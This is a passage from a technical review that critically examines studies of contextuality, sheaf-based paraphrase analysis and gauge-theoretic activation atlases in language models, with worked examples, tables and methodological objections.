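ε = tanh(½(p · (e₁ − e₂) + b₁ − b₂))

Nouns with similar vectors tend to get similar scores, so their probabilities are more even. Passing the sheaf test requires the two nouns' scores to differ by less than ln 1.4, or about 0.34, in all three sentences. The effect of vector similarity follows from the form of the output layer, so it would appear in any model with that kind of layer, even one that had learned nothing about reference.

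The distance between the nouns' vectors was the best of the four predictors tested, but it was weak. A cubic curve fitted to distance explained 0.9% of the variance in the signalling fraction and 0.5% of the variance in Δ across all instances, and 8.0% and 5.8% among the most similar nouns. The other three predictors, which were the difference between the nouns' constants and two measures of how evenly matched the words were in frequency, each explained no more than about 1%.

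### Would a quantum computer help?

Lo and colleagues interpret their counts as the first large-scale evidence of quantum-like contextuality in natural language. They argue that contextuality is a resource for quantum computers, so "quantum methods may be advantageous in language tasks". *A Model of Anaphoric Ambiguities using Sheaf Theoretic Quantum-like Contextuality and BERT* (2022), an earlier and smaller study of the same schema, expressed the hope of finding quantum algorithms that handle ambiguity better than classical computers. The 2024 paper concludes more cautiously, leaving open whether any such advantage exists.

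The experiment gives little reason to expect a quantum advantage. An ordinary computer running BERT produced all 52 million tables. Ideal quantum measurements can't produce the PR prism, so generating a table close to it isn't a natural task for a quantum computer.

*k-Contextuality as a Heuristic for Memory Separations in Learning* (2025) connects contextuality with computing resources more exactly. It defines a stronger property based on how many groups the contexts must be divided into before the conflict disappears, and relates this number to the memory that classical simulation methods need. The PR prism needs only two groups, one for the first two sentences and one for the third. By this measure, it is about the easiest contextual table to simulate, since a program only has to remember which group the current context is in.

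### Bell-type tests of newer models

BERT dates from 2018 and is tiny by current standards. Tests of newer models mostly use the Bell scenario, where the CHSH value can't exceed 2 if one joint distribution explains all the answers.

In *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* (2025), Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Gemini for good examples of "The Animal Acts". Each of four questions combined one pair of animals (horse or bear, tiger or cat) with one pair of sounds (growl or whinny, snort or meow). Across two versions of the prompt, each repeated 81 times, ChatGPT scored 2.25 and 3.09, and Gemini scored 2.12 and 4. The score for 81 people in an earlier study was 2.42.

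Knowing which animals make which sounds is enough for the maximum score of 4. The obvious answers are that the horse whinnies, the horse snorts, the tiger growls and the cat meows. With the coding that Aerts and colleagues chose, the first answer counts as −1 and the others as +1, and the CHSH formula subtracts the first from the sum of the others:

1 + 1 + 1 − (−1) = 4

The sounds on offer also affect the choice of animal. With the more neutral prompt, ChatGPT chose the tiger over the cat in 78% of replies when the sounds were growling and whinnying, but in only 4% when they were snorting and meowing. Adding up all such shifts gives a total signalling of Δ ≈ 4.5. Under Contextuality-by-Default, the data would therefore be contextual only if the CHSH value exceeded 6.5, but the largest possible value is 4. The human data fail the test for the same reason, with Δ ≈ 3.8.

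Sienicki (2026) made related objections in a published comment on the first version of the paper. A Bell test assumes that the system's hidden state doesn't depend on which question is asked, but a language model's internal state depends on the whole prompt. Sienicki also pointed out that a value of 4 exceeds the quantum limit of 2.83, so it can't be a sign of "stronger" quantum entanglement. In the later version, Aerts and colleagues reply in effect that the ban on signalling concerns physical distance, whereas they study how words behave differently in combination. Words do behave this way, but this is context-dependence in the linguist's sense, which can be described without quantum theory.

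Sienicki recommended using isolated copies of a model in the roles of Alice and Bob. Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues had already tried something similar in *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing* (2025). They used separate calls to a model, each with its own persona, to interpret sentences containing two ambiguous words, and a further call to sort each interpretation into one of two senses. Eight runs gave CHSH values from 1.2 to 2.8. The runs with values above 2 had 5 to 50 trials, and the largest run, with 200 trials, gave 1.83.

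Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2026), in *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language*, extended the test to 32 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They varied the sampling settings and ran ten trials for each combination. Of the 1,621 combinations, 577 gave values above 2. They conclude that no context-independent assignment of meanings to a model's internal states can fully explain its interpretations, which would limit what interpretability research can achieve.

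The design can't support this conclusion. The four calls share no state, so the product of their four distributions is a joint distribution that explains all the answers, which rules out contextuality. Each trial also includes answers for all four settings, so the CHSH combination can't exceed 2 in any complete trial, and neither can its average. Some published values reach 4, so they can't be plain averages over complete trials. Either the correlations come from different sets of trials, or the formula, which first converts the answers into a density matrix, computes a different quantity.

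Even a valid violation would not have this consequence for interpretability. It would rule out one fixed set of answers shared by all prompts, but researchers who study activations don't assume such a set exists. They measure the activation of "bank" after "pond" and after "loan" because it differs.

### Pronouns and office decisions

*Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026) tested how one pronoun affects a model's choice of another. Five open models of 7 to 22 billion parameters had to choose "he" or "she" in sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that ___ had completed the repair". Sometimes a similar sentence came first, with "his" or "her" referring to the customer. When it did, the customer's gender became the best predictor of the choice in most of the models, even though it gives no information about the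 mechanic's gender. Correlations with gender stereotypes mostly disappeared.

This is a clear and useful finding about context. The paper's further claim is that, depending on the model, 19% to 52% of sentence pairs are contextual under Contextuality-by-Default. That claim is doubtful, because the formula as printed estimates the correlation between two pronouns by multiplying their separate averages. If the averages are x and y in one order and x′ and y′ in the other, the formula requires

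|xy − x′y′| > |x − x′| + |y − y′|

This cannot happen when all the averages lie between −1 and 1, so the percentages must come from a different calculation. The experimenters also chose the first pronoun themselves, so they measured its effect on the second, which is signalling, rather than how two free choices vary together.

A simpler explanation for the effect is that the models often confused the two people. When asked which person the missing pronoun referred to, the models were right only 45% to 74% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. A model that confuses the mechanic with the customer will carry over the customer's gender.

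In *Evaluating Sovereign Enterprise Language Models with Ontology-Guided Distillation and Contextuality Auditing*, Tuan (2026) applied the standard correction to Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B. The models judged invented business cases by answering two of four yes-or-no questions at a time, such as whether an action was permitted and whether it was risky. In one insurance case, Gemma's correlation term was 3.83, above the classical limit of 2, but Δ was 1.83, which accounts for the whole excess. An earlier analysis had subtracted only half of Δ and so found apparent contextuality.

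The corrected degree of contextuality was zero in all eight groups of cases for both models. This was a small pilot by a co-founder of a company that sells such systems, with 12 replies per pair of questions. In 56 of the 64 sets of replies, the model gave the same two answers every time. Answers that never vary can't be contextual under this definition, so a better test would need questions that the model doesn't always answer the same way.

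## Separating content from wording with a sheaf over paraphrases

The contextuality tests applied sheaf theory to probabilities and looked only at a model's answers. A cellular sheaf works with vectors, so researchers can apply it to activations. In *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, Grant and Wang (2026) did this to try to separate the part of an activation that depends on a fact from the part that depends on its wording. They used paraphrases such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "Paris is home to the Eiffel Tower", which state the same fact but produce different activations. Their nine open models had 124 million to 13 billion parameters, and all were small or old by the standards of late 2026.

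### Cellular sheaves

A cellular sheaf on a graph consists of:

- a vector space for each node
- a vector space for each edge
- a linear map from each node's space to the space of each edge that touches it.

Mathematicians call the spaces stalks and the maps restriction maps. Two neighbouring nodes agree if their vectors become equal when mapped to the edge between them. A global section assigns one vector to each node so that all neighbours agree.

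The maps matter because the nodes may use different units. Suppose one node records a length in metres, its neighbour uses centimetres, and the edge uses metres. The first map multiplies by 1 and the second by 0.01. The values 2 and 200 therefore agree, while 2 and 150 disagree by 0.5 metres.

The coboundary, δ, lists these disagreements. For an edge e from node u to node v, with restriction maps F_u and F_v, it is:

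(δx)_e = F_v x_v − F_u x_u

The sheaf Laplacian is L = δᵀδ. Multiplying it by x on both sides gives the total squared disagreement:

xᵀLx = Σₑ ‖(δx)_e‖²

This total is 0 for global sections and positive for everything else. *Toward a Spectral Theory of Cellular Sheaves* (Hansen and Ghrist, 2018) studies the eigenvalues of L, extending a well-developed theory for ordinary graphs. *Sheaf theory* (Ayzenberg, Gebhart and colleagues, 2025) describes global sections as states of consensus and the total as the distance from consensus.

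The global sections form a space called H⁰. A second space, H¹, describes disagreements that no choice of node vectors could produce. For example, suppose three people in a circle each claim to be 1 cm taller than the next. Any two of the claims can be true together, but all three would make each person 3 cm taller than themselves. Such conflicts can't occur without a loop if the restriction maps can produce every value in an edge's space.

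### Paraphrases as edges

Grant and Wang's basic method has five steps:

1. Run a model on pairs of paraphrases. Average each sentence's token activations, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, to get one vector per sentence.
2. Make each sentence a node and join each pair of paraphrases by an edge.
3. Use the same projection P as the restriction map everywhere. It reduces an activation to 128 numbers, which PCA chooses to keep at least 98% of the variance.
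4. Subtract the projected vectors of each pair to get a difference Δᵢ.
5. Find the eigenvectors of the matrix M = (1/N) Σᵢ ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ, where N is the number of pairs.

Each direction's eigenvalue is the average squared difference between paraphrases along it. Grant and Wang treat the 20 directions with the lowest eigenvalues as content and the 20 with the highest as wording.

Here is an example with two pairs in two dimensions and no projection:

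| Sentence | Activation |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris | (4, 1) |
| Paris is home to the Eiffel Tower | (5, 4) |
| The Colosseum is in Rome | (2, 2) |
| Rome is home to the Colosseum | (1, 5) |

The differences between paraphrases are (1, 3) and (−1, 3). Averaging the outer product of each difference with itself gives a matrix M with 1 and 9 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the first axis is the content direction and the second is the wording direction. In the full plane, the first Eiffel Tower sentence is 3.2 from its paraphrase but 2.2 from the first Colosseum sentence, which has the same structure. Along the content direction alone, the paraphrase is closer, at a distance of 1 compared with 2 for the Colosseum sentence.

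Grant and Wang use the same symbol for two different matrices, M and the sheaf Laplacian, and explain the difference. M describes how these particular activations violate the requirement that paraphrases match. The sheaf Laplacian encodes only the requirement itself, so it would be the same for any other activations. In this example, it is an 8-by-8 matrix of zeros, ones and minus ones.

Grant and Wang prove that M = PᵀCP, where C is the covariance matrix of the paraphrase differences, so the single-layer method is a standard covariance calculation. Speech researchers have long used a nearly identical calculation, called nuisance attribute projection, to recognise speakers. Hosseini-Kivanani (2026), in *Simple Language Normalization Wins*, took the differences between the same speaker's vectors in different languages, found the 30 directions in which these differences varied most, and removed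 those directions. This lowered the error score on new speakers from 8.92 to 8.40. The main difference between the two methods is that Grant and Wang keep only the most stable directions, while speech researchers remove only the least stable ones.

### Finding a fact in other words

Grant and Wang took facts, such as Pierre Curie's field of work, from CounterFact, a dataset introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They fitted the content directions on 350 facts and tested them on another 150. Given a paraphrase, the method had to pick the right fact from those with the same relation, such as different people's fields of work.

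Their main baseline was *LEACE* (2023), which stops linear classifiers from detecting a labelled concept while changing the activations as little as possible. The last column of the table gives the better result from two methods that used labels for the fact each training sentence expressed. Those results come from a second run, in which the content directions scored within 1 point of their figures in the table.

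| Model | Raw activations | After LEACE | 20 content directions | Methods with fact labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 43.1% | 43.1% | 85.3% | 88.3% |
| Phi-2 | 69.1% | 69.1% | 87.1% | 84.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.7% | 77.7% | 87.1% | 90.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 81.3% | 81.3% | 82.8% | 88.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 49.4% | 49.4% | 64.1% | 72.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54.4% | 54.4% | 77.9% | 76.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 68.2% | 68.2% | 80.4% | 84.4% |
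| Llama-3-8B | 72.7% | 72.7% | 88.0% | 86.5% |

The content directions beat LEACE by 17.1 points on average, but LEACE scored exactly the same as the raw activations in every model, so the 17.1 points are effectively a gain over raw activations. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that LEACE has so little effect here because it removes at most one direction for a concept with two values, such as "paraphrase" and "not a paraphrase". In Llama, that leaves at least 4,095 of 4,096 directions. LEACE was also designed to erase information, not to retrieve it.

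The methods with fact labels did best on five of the eight models. Grant and Wang emphasise that their method needs no such labels, but it must be told which sentences are paraphrases, and in CounterFact this is almost the same information. Two models trained specifically to compare sentences scored 97.5% and 99.1%.

The gain seems to come mainly from discarding wording. In GPT-2, keeping all 128 directions gave 35.9%, and dropping the 48 most variable ones raised this to 87.8%. The original PCA projection matters much less. It averaged 81.6% across the eight models, compared with 74.2% for a random projection to 128 dimensions and 77.5% for no projection. A further baseline would be to remove only the most variable directions from the full activation, as speech researchers do.

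The content directions also lose some content. In an easier test with 60 facts, where the wrong answers could have any relation, raw activations did better on four of six models, including Mistral, where they scored 100% and the content directions scored 80.7%. When Grant and Wang fitted the projection to paraphrases of news sentences or questions instead of CounterFact, the average on the harder test fell to between 55.9% and 59.8%. This still beats the top 20 principal components but is below the 64.5% average for raw activations.

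Shared names could also make the task easier than it looks. According to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), each CounterFact paraphrase restates the same subject and relation, so "Pierre Curie" would appear in the question and the right answer but not in the wrong answers. A baseline that counts shared words would measure how much this helps.

A test with translations suggests that shared words aren't the whole explanation. Using Llama-3-8B, Grant and Wang fitted content directions to 100 pairs of English and French sentences and tested them on another 100. With these directions, they matched English sentences to their French translations in 78% of cases, compared with 59% using raw activations. From French to English, the content directions did slightly worse than raw activations, at 76% against 82%.

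### Removing the wording directions

Grant and Wang ran two kinds of ablation to see how much the model's output depends on the wording directions. In the first, they ranked the numbers in an activation by how much they differed between paraphrases. Setting the top 20 or 64 to zero changed the model's output 5.6 to 26.5 times as much as zeroing control numbers did, depending on the model.

The controls were the remaining numbers whose variability was closest to the average of the top group. Because the most variable numbers were in the top group, the controls had only 13% to 53% of that group's total variability. Grant and Wang acknowledge that this explains part of the effect. Setting a number to zero also removes its average value, which may be large for numbers that vary a lot. Replacing each number with its average, as Ait Hou and Hwa did in their neuron ablations, would avoid that problem.

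In the second kind, they removed the top 20 eigenvectors themselves. This changed the next-token distribution more than removing 20 random directions did, by a median factor over layers that ranged from 17.8 for GPT-2 to 398 for Mistral. But 20 random directions out of 4,096 contain on average only about 0.5% of an activation's squared length, so removing them should have little effect.

The ablation also nearly eliminated correct answers. Mistral's answers contained the right name in 46.7% of cases before the ablation and in none afterwards, while Llama-2-7B's rate fell from 47.3% to 4.7%. Ablating random directions chosen to match the wording directions more closely left both scores almost unchanged. This counts against the idea that the wording directions carry only wording, because a model that lost only its choice of words should still be able to give the Eiffel Tower's location. The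 directions may also carry some content, or removing them may disrupt the model's writing in general. The very large change in Mistral's next-token distribution makes general disruption plausible.

Removing the 20 content directions usually had less effect than removing random ones. The ratio of the two effects was between 0.19 and 0.74 in eight of the nine models, and 2.21 in OLMo-2. These directions came from news paraphrases, so they may differ from those that worked well on CounterFact. Still, the result suggests that directions can be good for identifying a sentence's content but have little influence on the model's next word.

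### Steering without losing the facts

If wording and content occupy different directions, it should be possible to change a model's style while leaving its facts alone. Grant and Wang tried this by adding vectors 0.3 times as long as the average activation. The table shows how often the output still contained the right name:

| Model | Best sheaf version | Sheaf with PCA | Whole style vector | Random vector |
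|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 31.0% | 12.1% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 32.7% | 32.7% | 29.6% | 32.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.1% | 26.1% | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 41.6% | 29.8% | 31.7% | 39.4% |

On Llama-2-7B, the best sheaf version clearly helped and beat PIXEL, another recent steering method, which kept 21.1%. On the other three models, random vectors did about as well or better. With weaker steering, a sheaf version beat random vectors by 1 to 2 points on Mistral and Llama-3-8B.

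The projection made a big difference on Llama-2-7B. The version that kept 31.0% of facts chose directions in which paraphrases differ most relative to the total variation, which is again a calculation with covariance matrices. The most direct way to use the content directions is to remove them from the style vector before adding it, but on this model the result was 13.7% with or without this step.

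The experiment also doesn't show that the style changed as intended. Any output that differed from the original counted as a change of style, so every method, including random vectors, scored 100%. Someone would have to judge whether the new text had the target style.

### Harmonic mass

Grant and Wang extended the graph over several layers because they needed loops to get a nontrivial H¹. Each node is one sentence at one layer. Edges join paraphrases within a layer and each sentence to itself in the next layer. A pair of paraphrases at two neighbouring layers forms a square, so N pairs over L layers have N(L − 1) independent loops.

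PCA gives each layer its own axes, so before comparing two layers, Grant and Wang fit a rotation that best maps the first layer's vectors to the second's. The edge between the layers holds the difference that remains after the rotation. The harmonic mass is the share of the total squared edge differences that no choice of node vectors could produce, as in the circle of people who each claim to be taller than the next. It is 0 if the differences around every loop cancel out. With two layers, random differences would give 0.25 on average.

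They compared it with steering fragility, measured by how many facts survive a random vector:

| Model | Harmonic mass, 2 layers | Harmonic mass, 4 layers | Facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 39.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.001 | 0.002 | 36.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.018 | 34.3% |
| Phi-2 | 0.033 | 0.126 | 27.5% |
| GPT-2 | 0.036 | 0.107 | 9.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.079 | 0.071 | 4.2% |

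With two layers, the rank correlation between harmonic mass and fragility is 0.90 (p = 0.014). With four or eight layers, Grant and Wang's figures give 0.77, which is just short of significance at the 5% level. In all these cases, and with larger projections, the three sturdiest models have the three lowest masses. But there are only 20 ways to pick three models out of six, so a perfect split would happen by chance 5% of the time. Grant and Wang say that they would need more models to use harmonic mass as a predictor. Llama-2-13B would be a good addition, since they have already steered it and found it much sturdier than Llama-2-7B.

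The measure of fragility is also flawed, because it counts the facts in the steered output without adjusting for how many the model knew before steering. GPT-2 seems fragile in the table largely because it knew so few. In the ablation tests, it gave the right name only 15% of the time without any intervention, so keeping 9.1% after steering means it lost about two fifths of its facts, while Llama-2-7B lost about nine tenths.

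A more basic problem is what harmonic mass measures. Let d be the difference between two paraphrases at the first layer and R the fitted rotation. Adding up the differences around the square cancels all the activations from the second layer and leaves

(I − Rᵀ)d

The total is therefore zero whenever R is the identity, even if the model treats the two paraphrases very differently in the second layer. It can also be large when the model does nothing at all to them, because R depends on the axes that PCA happens to choose. PCA determines each axis only up to its sign. The next table shows one pair of sentences, a and b, with one number each and identical relations in both layers. The only change is to reverse the second layer's axis:

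| | Original axis | Reversed axis |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, a and b | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Second layer, a and b | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| R | 1 | −1 |
| Paraphrase difference, first layer | 2 | 2 |
| Paraphrase difference, second layer | 2 | −2 |
| Total around the square | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Harmonic mass | 0 | 0.5 |

The edges between layers contribute nothing here because R matches the layers perfectly. Software usually fixes the signs of the PCA axes by some convention, and that choice affects the result. Grant and Wang note that they evaluate the mass in PCA coordinates. Recalculating it with randomly reversed axes would show whether the ranking of the six models changes.

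### What the sheaf adds

The retrieval, ablation and steering results need only covariances. Grant and Wang call the wording directions "H¹ directions", but they say the name is a mnemonic. The single-layer graph has no loops, so its H¹ is zero.

Only the harmonic mass requires more than covariances to calculate, and even it uses little sheaf structure. Grant and Wang calculate it with identity maps on all edges, which amounts to ordinary graph theory applied to each coordinate separately. If they used the fitted rotations as restriction maps instead, the edge differences would be exactly the coboundary of the activations, and the harmonic mass would be zero for every model.

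Several of their own experiments tested whether loops or a richer sheaf help:

- **Rings of paraphrases.** Joining all the paraphrases of a fact in a ring raised retrieval by 6.5 points on average over using pairs. An open chain with the same number of edges did just as well, to within 0.5 points. The gain therefore comes from comparing more paraphrases of each fact, not from closing the loop.
- **Directions from H¹.** They built a graph with loops through related facts and used its H¹ to choose directions for retrieval. On GPT-2, this scored 36.3%, compared with 49.1% for random directions.
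- **Holonomy.** They gave each node its own projection and measured the net rotation around loops. In all four models tested, it was slightly higher than when they shuffled the paraphrases among facts, but not significantly so (p = 0.10 to 0.33).
- **Training.** They trained small projections on top of frozen models to predict how similar people find two sentences. Leaving out the maps between layers and the loop term gave slightly better results, with a correlation of 0.668 instead of 0.658 on GPT-2.

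These negative results are useful, and Grant and Wang deserve credit for reporting them. The experiment that gives each node its own projection is the closest to a real test of a sheaf, because their reduction to covariance no longer applies. But it used only six tokens per node to fit rotations in eight dimensions, and the measured rotations shrank as they added tokens. Some of the holonomy was therefore noise, and a larger sample might still reveal a real effect. Comparing models of different widths, or a text model with an image model, would also require different projections, and they leave these comparisons for later work.

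Simple averages can also separate meaning from form. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, averaged the activations of a sentence's translations into six languages to get a vector for its meaning. They averaged unrelated sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech to get a vector for its syntax. They then removed one or the other from the sentence's activation in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters:

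| Removed | Syntax classified correctly | Paraphrase among the top three matches |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| Meaning vector | 85% | 66% |
| Syntax vector | 10% | 90% |
| Another sentence's meaning vector | 85% | 83% |
| Another structure's syntax vector | 81% | 85% |

Removing the syntax vector made paraphrases slightly easier to find, which fits Grant and Wang's finding that discarding wording helps retrieval. Control vectors taken from the wrong sentences had little effect. However, the meaning vector requires translations of each sentence, while Grant and Wang's directions can be applied to new facts without paraphrases of them. The covariance method has this advantage with or without the sheaf.

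### Paraphrase and word sense

The paraphrase experiments don't directly test word sense, because they change the words and keep the meaning, whereas a word like "bank" stays the same while its meaning changes with context. They also average activations over all the tokens in a sentence, so they can't show what happened to the activation of any one word.

The two questions are still related. If "The river bank was muddy" becomes "The side of the river was muddy", the riverside meaning is part of what stays the same. Activations should then vary little between paraphrases along the direction that separates riverside from financial meanings, so that direction might be one of the content directions. But a low eigenvalue isn't enough to identify it, because a direction along which all activations are equal would also have an eigenvalue of 0 but carry no information.

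Ait Hou and Hwa found that the same word in two senses has more similar activations than two synonyms do. If paraphrases separate content from wording, this order should reverse in the content directions, so that "bank" beside a river is closer to "shore" than to "bank" in a sentence about loans. To test this, one could fit the directions to pairs of sentences in which a synonym replaces one word, using that word's activation instead of the sentence average. For causal models, the clue to the word's sense would have to come before the word. The test should use words left out of the fitting and compare the content directions with equally many random directions and with a linear probe for word sense.

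## Local feature maps that may not fit together

Grant and Wang mostly used one projection for all sentences, which assumes that a direction means the same thing everywhere. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (Javidnia, 2026) drops that assumption. A sparse autoencoder has one dictionary for all contexts, but a model that packs features into overlapping directions (superposition) might use the same direction for one thing in prose and another in code. Javidnia therefore gives each cluster of activations its own axes, called a chart, and measures the mismatch between neighbouring charts. Together the charts form an atlas, like a set of overlapping maps. If "bank" after "pond" and "bank" after "loan" fall into different clusters, a feature from one chart might need translating before it can be used in the other.

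### Building the atlas

The main experiment uses about 200,000 activations from layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, taken from encyclopedia articles, web pages and code. Each activation has 3,072 numbers. The method has five steps:

1. Sort the activations into 128 clusters and link each cluster to those with the nearest centres.
2. In each cluster, use PCA to find the 32 directions along which the activations vary most. These are the chart's axes.
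3. For each linked pair, take the activations that lie between the two clusters. Write each one in both charts' coordinates, fit a linear map from one set to the other, and keep only its rotation, Q.
4. Find a second rotation, P, that lines up the two sets of axes directly, without looking at the activations.
5. Multiply the disagreements between Q and P around closed loops of clusters.

The largest connected part of the atlas has 90 clusters and 173 links. Joining 90 clusters without loops takes 89 links, so each of the other 84 closes a loop.

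### Jamming

Jamming compares the number of features active at once with the number of directions that matter for the model's predictions. Javidnia fits a separate dictionary of 256 features to each of 40 clusters. For a token with feature strengths zᵢ, the effective number of active features is (Σ|zᵢ|)² / Σzᵢ². Strengths of 3, 3, 0 and 0 give 36/18 = 2.

To count the directions, one measures how much a small change in each feature would alter the model's prediction loss, averages the products of these sensitivities into a matrix, and divides the square of the sum of its eigenvalues by the sum of their squares. Eigenvalues of 4 and 1 give 25/17 = 1.47 directions. With two active features, the jamming index is 2/1.47 = 1.36, which means there are more active features than directions.

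When there are more features than dimensions, some features must overlap. If m vectors of length 1 share r dimensions, the squared cosines over all ordered pairs of distinct vectors add up to at least m²/r − m. For example, three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane reach this minimum, because their six ordered pairs each have a squared cosine of 0.25, for a total of 1.5. Javidnia used a weighted version of this rule and found a positive lower bound on interference in 35 of the 40 clusters. No cluster violated the bound, but this was guaranteed because the inequality holds for any vectors of length 1, including random ones.

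The correlation between how jammed a cluster is and how much interference it has was 0.63 in Llama, but 0.03 in Qwen 2.5 3B and −0.08 in Gemma 2 2B. Within Llama, it ranged from 0.81 at layer 8 to 0.07 at layer 24. The jamming index therefore doesn't predict interference in general.

### Shearing and holonomy

Shearing is the disagreement between the two rotations on a single link:

D_shear = ‖Q − P‖ / (2√k)

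Here k is the number of axes, 32, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 0 if the rotations agree, about 0.71 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they are opposite. The average over Llama's 173 links was 0.20, the same score as turning every plane by about 23 degrees.

Holonomy is the net change left over after going around a loop. Each link contributes a disagreement PᵀQ, and their product around the loop is h. The score is:

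D_hol = ‖h − I‖ / √(2k)

Suppose three charts, A, B and C, have two axes each, and the disagreements on the links A to B, B to C and C to A are rotations of 20, 30 and 10 degrees. Rotation angles in a plane add, so the loop fails to close by 60 degrees. The score is then √(1 − cos 60°) ≈ 0.71.

A random rotation scores about 1 on average. The maximum is √2 (about 1.41), for a half-turn in every plane. The paper gives the maximum as 1, but one of its own control runs scored 1.045.

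Llama's mean score was 0.554, equivalent to turning every plane by 46 degrees. Some fitted maps almost flatten a direction, which makes their rotations unreliable, so Javidnia also removed the worst links:

| Filter | Loops left | Mean holonomy | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 0.554 | 0.842 |
| Mild | 46 | 0.517 | 0.799 |
| Strong | 29 | 0.508 | 0.799 |
| Strongest | 17 | 0.456 | 0.789 |

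Unreliable links may have inflated the original score, but the 17 surviving loops may also be shorter than the ones that disappeared, or differ from them in some other way.

### What the checks establish

Two of Javidnia's other results also follow from algebra. In the first, suitable changes to the matrices remove the disagreement on all 89 tree links, and what remains on each other link equals its loop product. The numbers matched almost to rounding error, as they would for any set of rotations. The second uses the shearing score to give a lower bound on the average error from using P instead of Q. These checks can help find bugs in the code, but they can't tell us anything about Llama.

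Mean holonomy stayed between 0.54 and 0.58 when the number of clusters, axes or neighbours changed. The result is therefore unlikely to come from a lucky choice of settings, but an artefact of the method could be just as stable.

The main control replaced each chart's PCA axes with random ones. Mean holonomy rose to 1.002 and median shearing rose from 0.21 to 0.64, close to the values for unrelated rotations. So the PCA axes of neighbouring clusters are related, as expected for clusters that lie close together. The paper did not test a case where a single dictionary does suffice, and the method could report disagreement there too.

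A flat plane shows how. Suppose that two charts keep one axis each, along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), and that four activations lie between them:

| Activation | First chart | Second chart |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 0.4 |
| (2, −1) | 0.4 | 2 |
| (−2, 1) | −0.4 | −2 |
| (−2, −1) | −2 | −0.4 |

The two coordinates always have the same sign, so the fitted map keeps the sign and Q = 1. But the axes have a dot product of −0.28, so lining them up directly means reversing one, and P = −1. Shearing is at its maximum of 1, even though two ordinary coordinates describe every activation perfectly. Q and P differ because each chart keeps only one of the two dimensions, and they would be identical if each chart kept both. Javidnia's charts keep 32 of 3,072 dimensions.

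Another problem with the loop product is that it depends on arbitrary choices of axes. Each disagreement PᵀQ goes from one chart to its neighbour and back, so it is a rotation written in the first chart's axes. The product therefore multiplies rotations written in three different sets of axes, those of A, B and C. In the example above, reversing one of B's axes changes its rotation from 30 degrees to −30 and leaves the other two unchanged. The total becomes 20 − 30 + 10 = 0, so the loop now closes. Grant and Wang's harmonic mass has the same problem.

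Javidnia proves that certain transformations leave the score unchanged, but reversing a chart's axis is not one of them. Multiplying the maps that lead from each chart to the next would fix this, because the product carries a vector around the loop and B's choice of axes cancels out. *Do Sheaf Neural Networks Use Holonomy?* (2026) defines holonomy this way for triangles in graph networks.

The reported holonomy may also just be accumulated shearing. If the disagreements on successive links are unrelated in direction, their average cosines multiply. A shearing score of D corresponds to an average cosine of 1 − 2D², so a loop of four links should have a holonomy of about √(1 − (1 − 2D²)⁴). This formula comes close to the measured values in most of the Llama layers that Javidnia tested:

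| Layer | Median shearing | Holonomy expected from shearing | Mean holonomy measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.262 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.214 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 12 | 0.162 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 0.206 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.208 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 24 | 0.225 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The loop length of four links is the best fit here rather than a measured value. Qwen and Gemma would need loops of five or six links. A proper check would compare each loop's holonomy with the shearing on its own links.

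Javidnia leaves tests on downstream tasks to future work. A useful test would be to train a probe in one cluster and carry it to another by two different routes. This would show whether the probe works worse where shearing is high, and whether the two routes give different answers where holonomy is high. Shearing and holonomy would need to predict these results better than a simple baseline, the distance between the clusters' centres. Grant and Wang's paraphrase experiment, the nearest existing comparison, found no significant difference between real and shuffled loops.

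One can also test the premise without loops by comparing how well one model fits all the data with how well it fits parts of it. *Sheaves as a Framework for Understanding and Interpreting Model Fit* (Kvinge, Joslyn and colleagues, 2021) builds a sheaf statistic for this comparison and applies it to an image network. In its toy example, six researchers average 5.83 publications, but the two who belong to both collaborations average 7.5, an inconsistency of 1.67. For Llama, one could compare a single dictionary with local dictionaries that have the same total number of features. Shafran and colleagues came close to making this comparison, and their activation regions mostly had no advantage over a single model.

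### Loops in the input

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy*, instead change an input image in 12 small steps that form a loop back to the original. For each step, they find the rotation that best matches the network's features around one point to those around the next. They then multiply the rotations together. They tested small image networks, not language models.

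The values are tiny, averaging about 0.0000005 on a scale from 0 to 1 for two layers of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. In one check on a network for handwritten digits, a "loop" that never left its starting point scored higher (0.00000031) than real loops of small radius (about 0.00000024).

To avoid noise, the published algorithm uses the same neighbouring examples, with the same centre, for both ends of each step. It therefore computes the rotation that best matches a set of points to itself, which is no rotation, whatever the network does. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis use this to prove that linear networks have zero holonomy, but their proof doesn't use linearity. If the code follows the algorithm, the reported values are numerical error. When they used separate neighbours for the two ends, the score rose to 0.22, which they attribute to mismatched samples.

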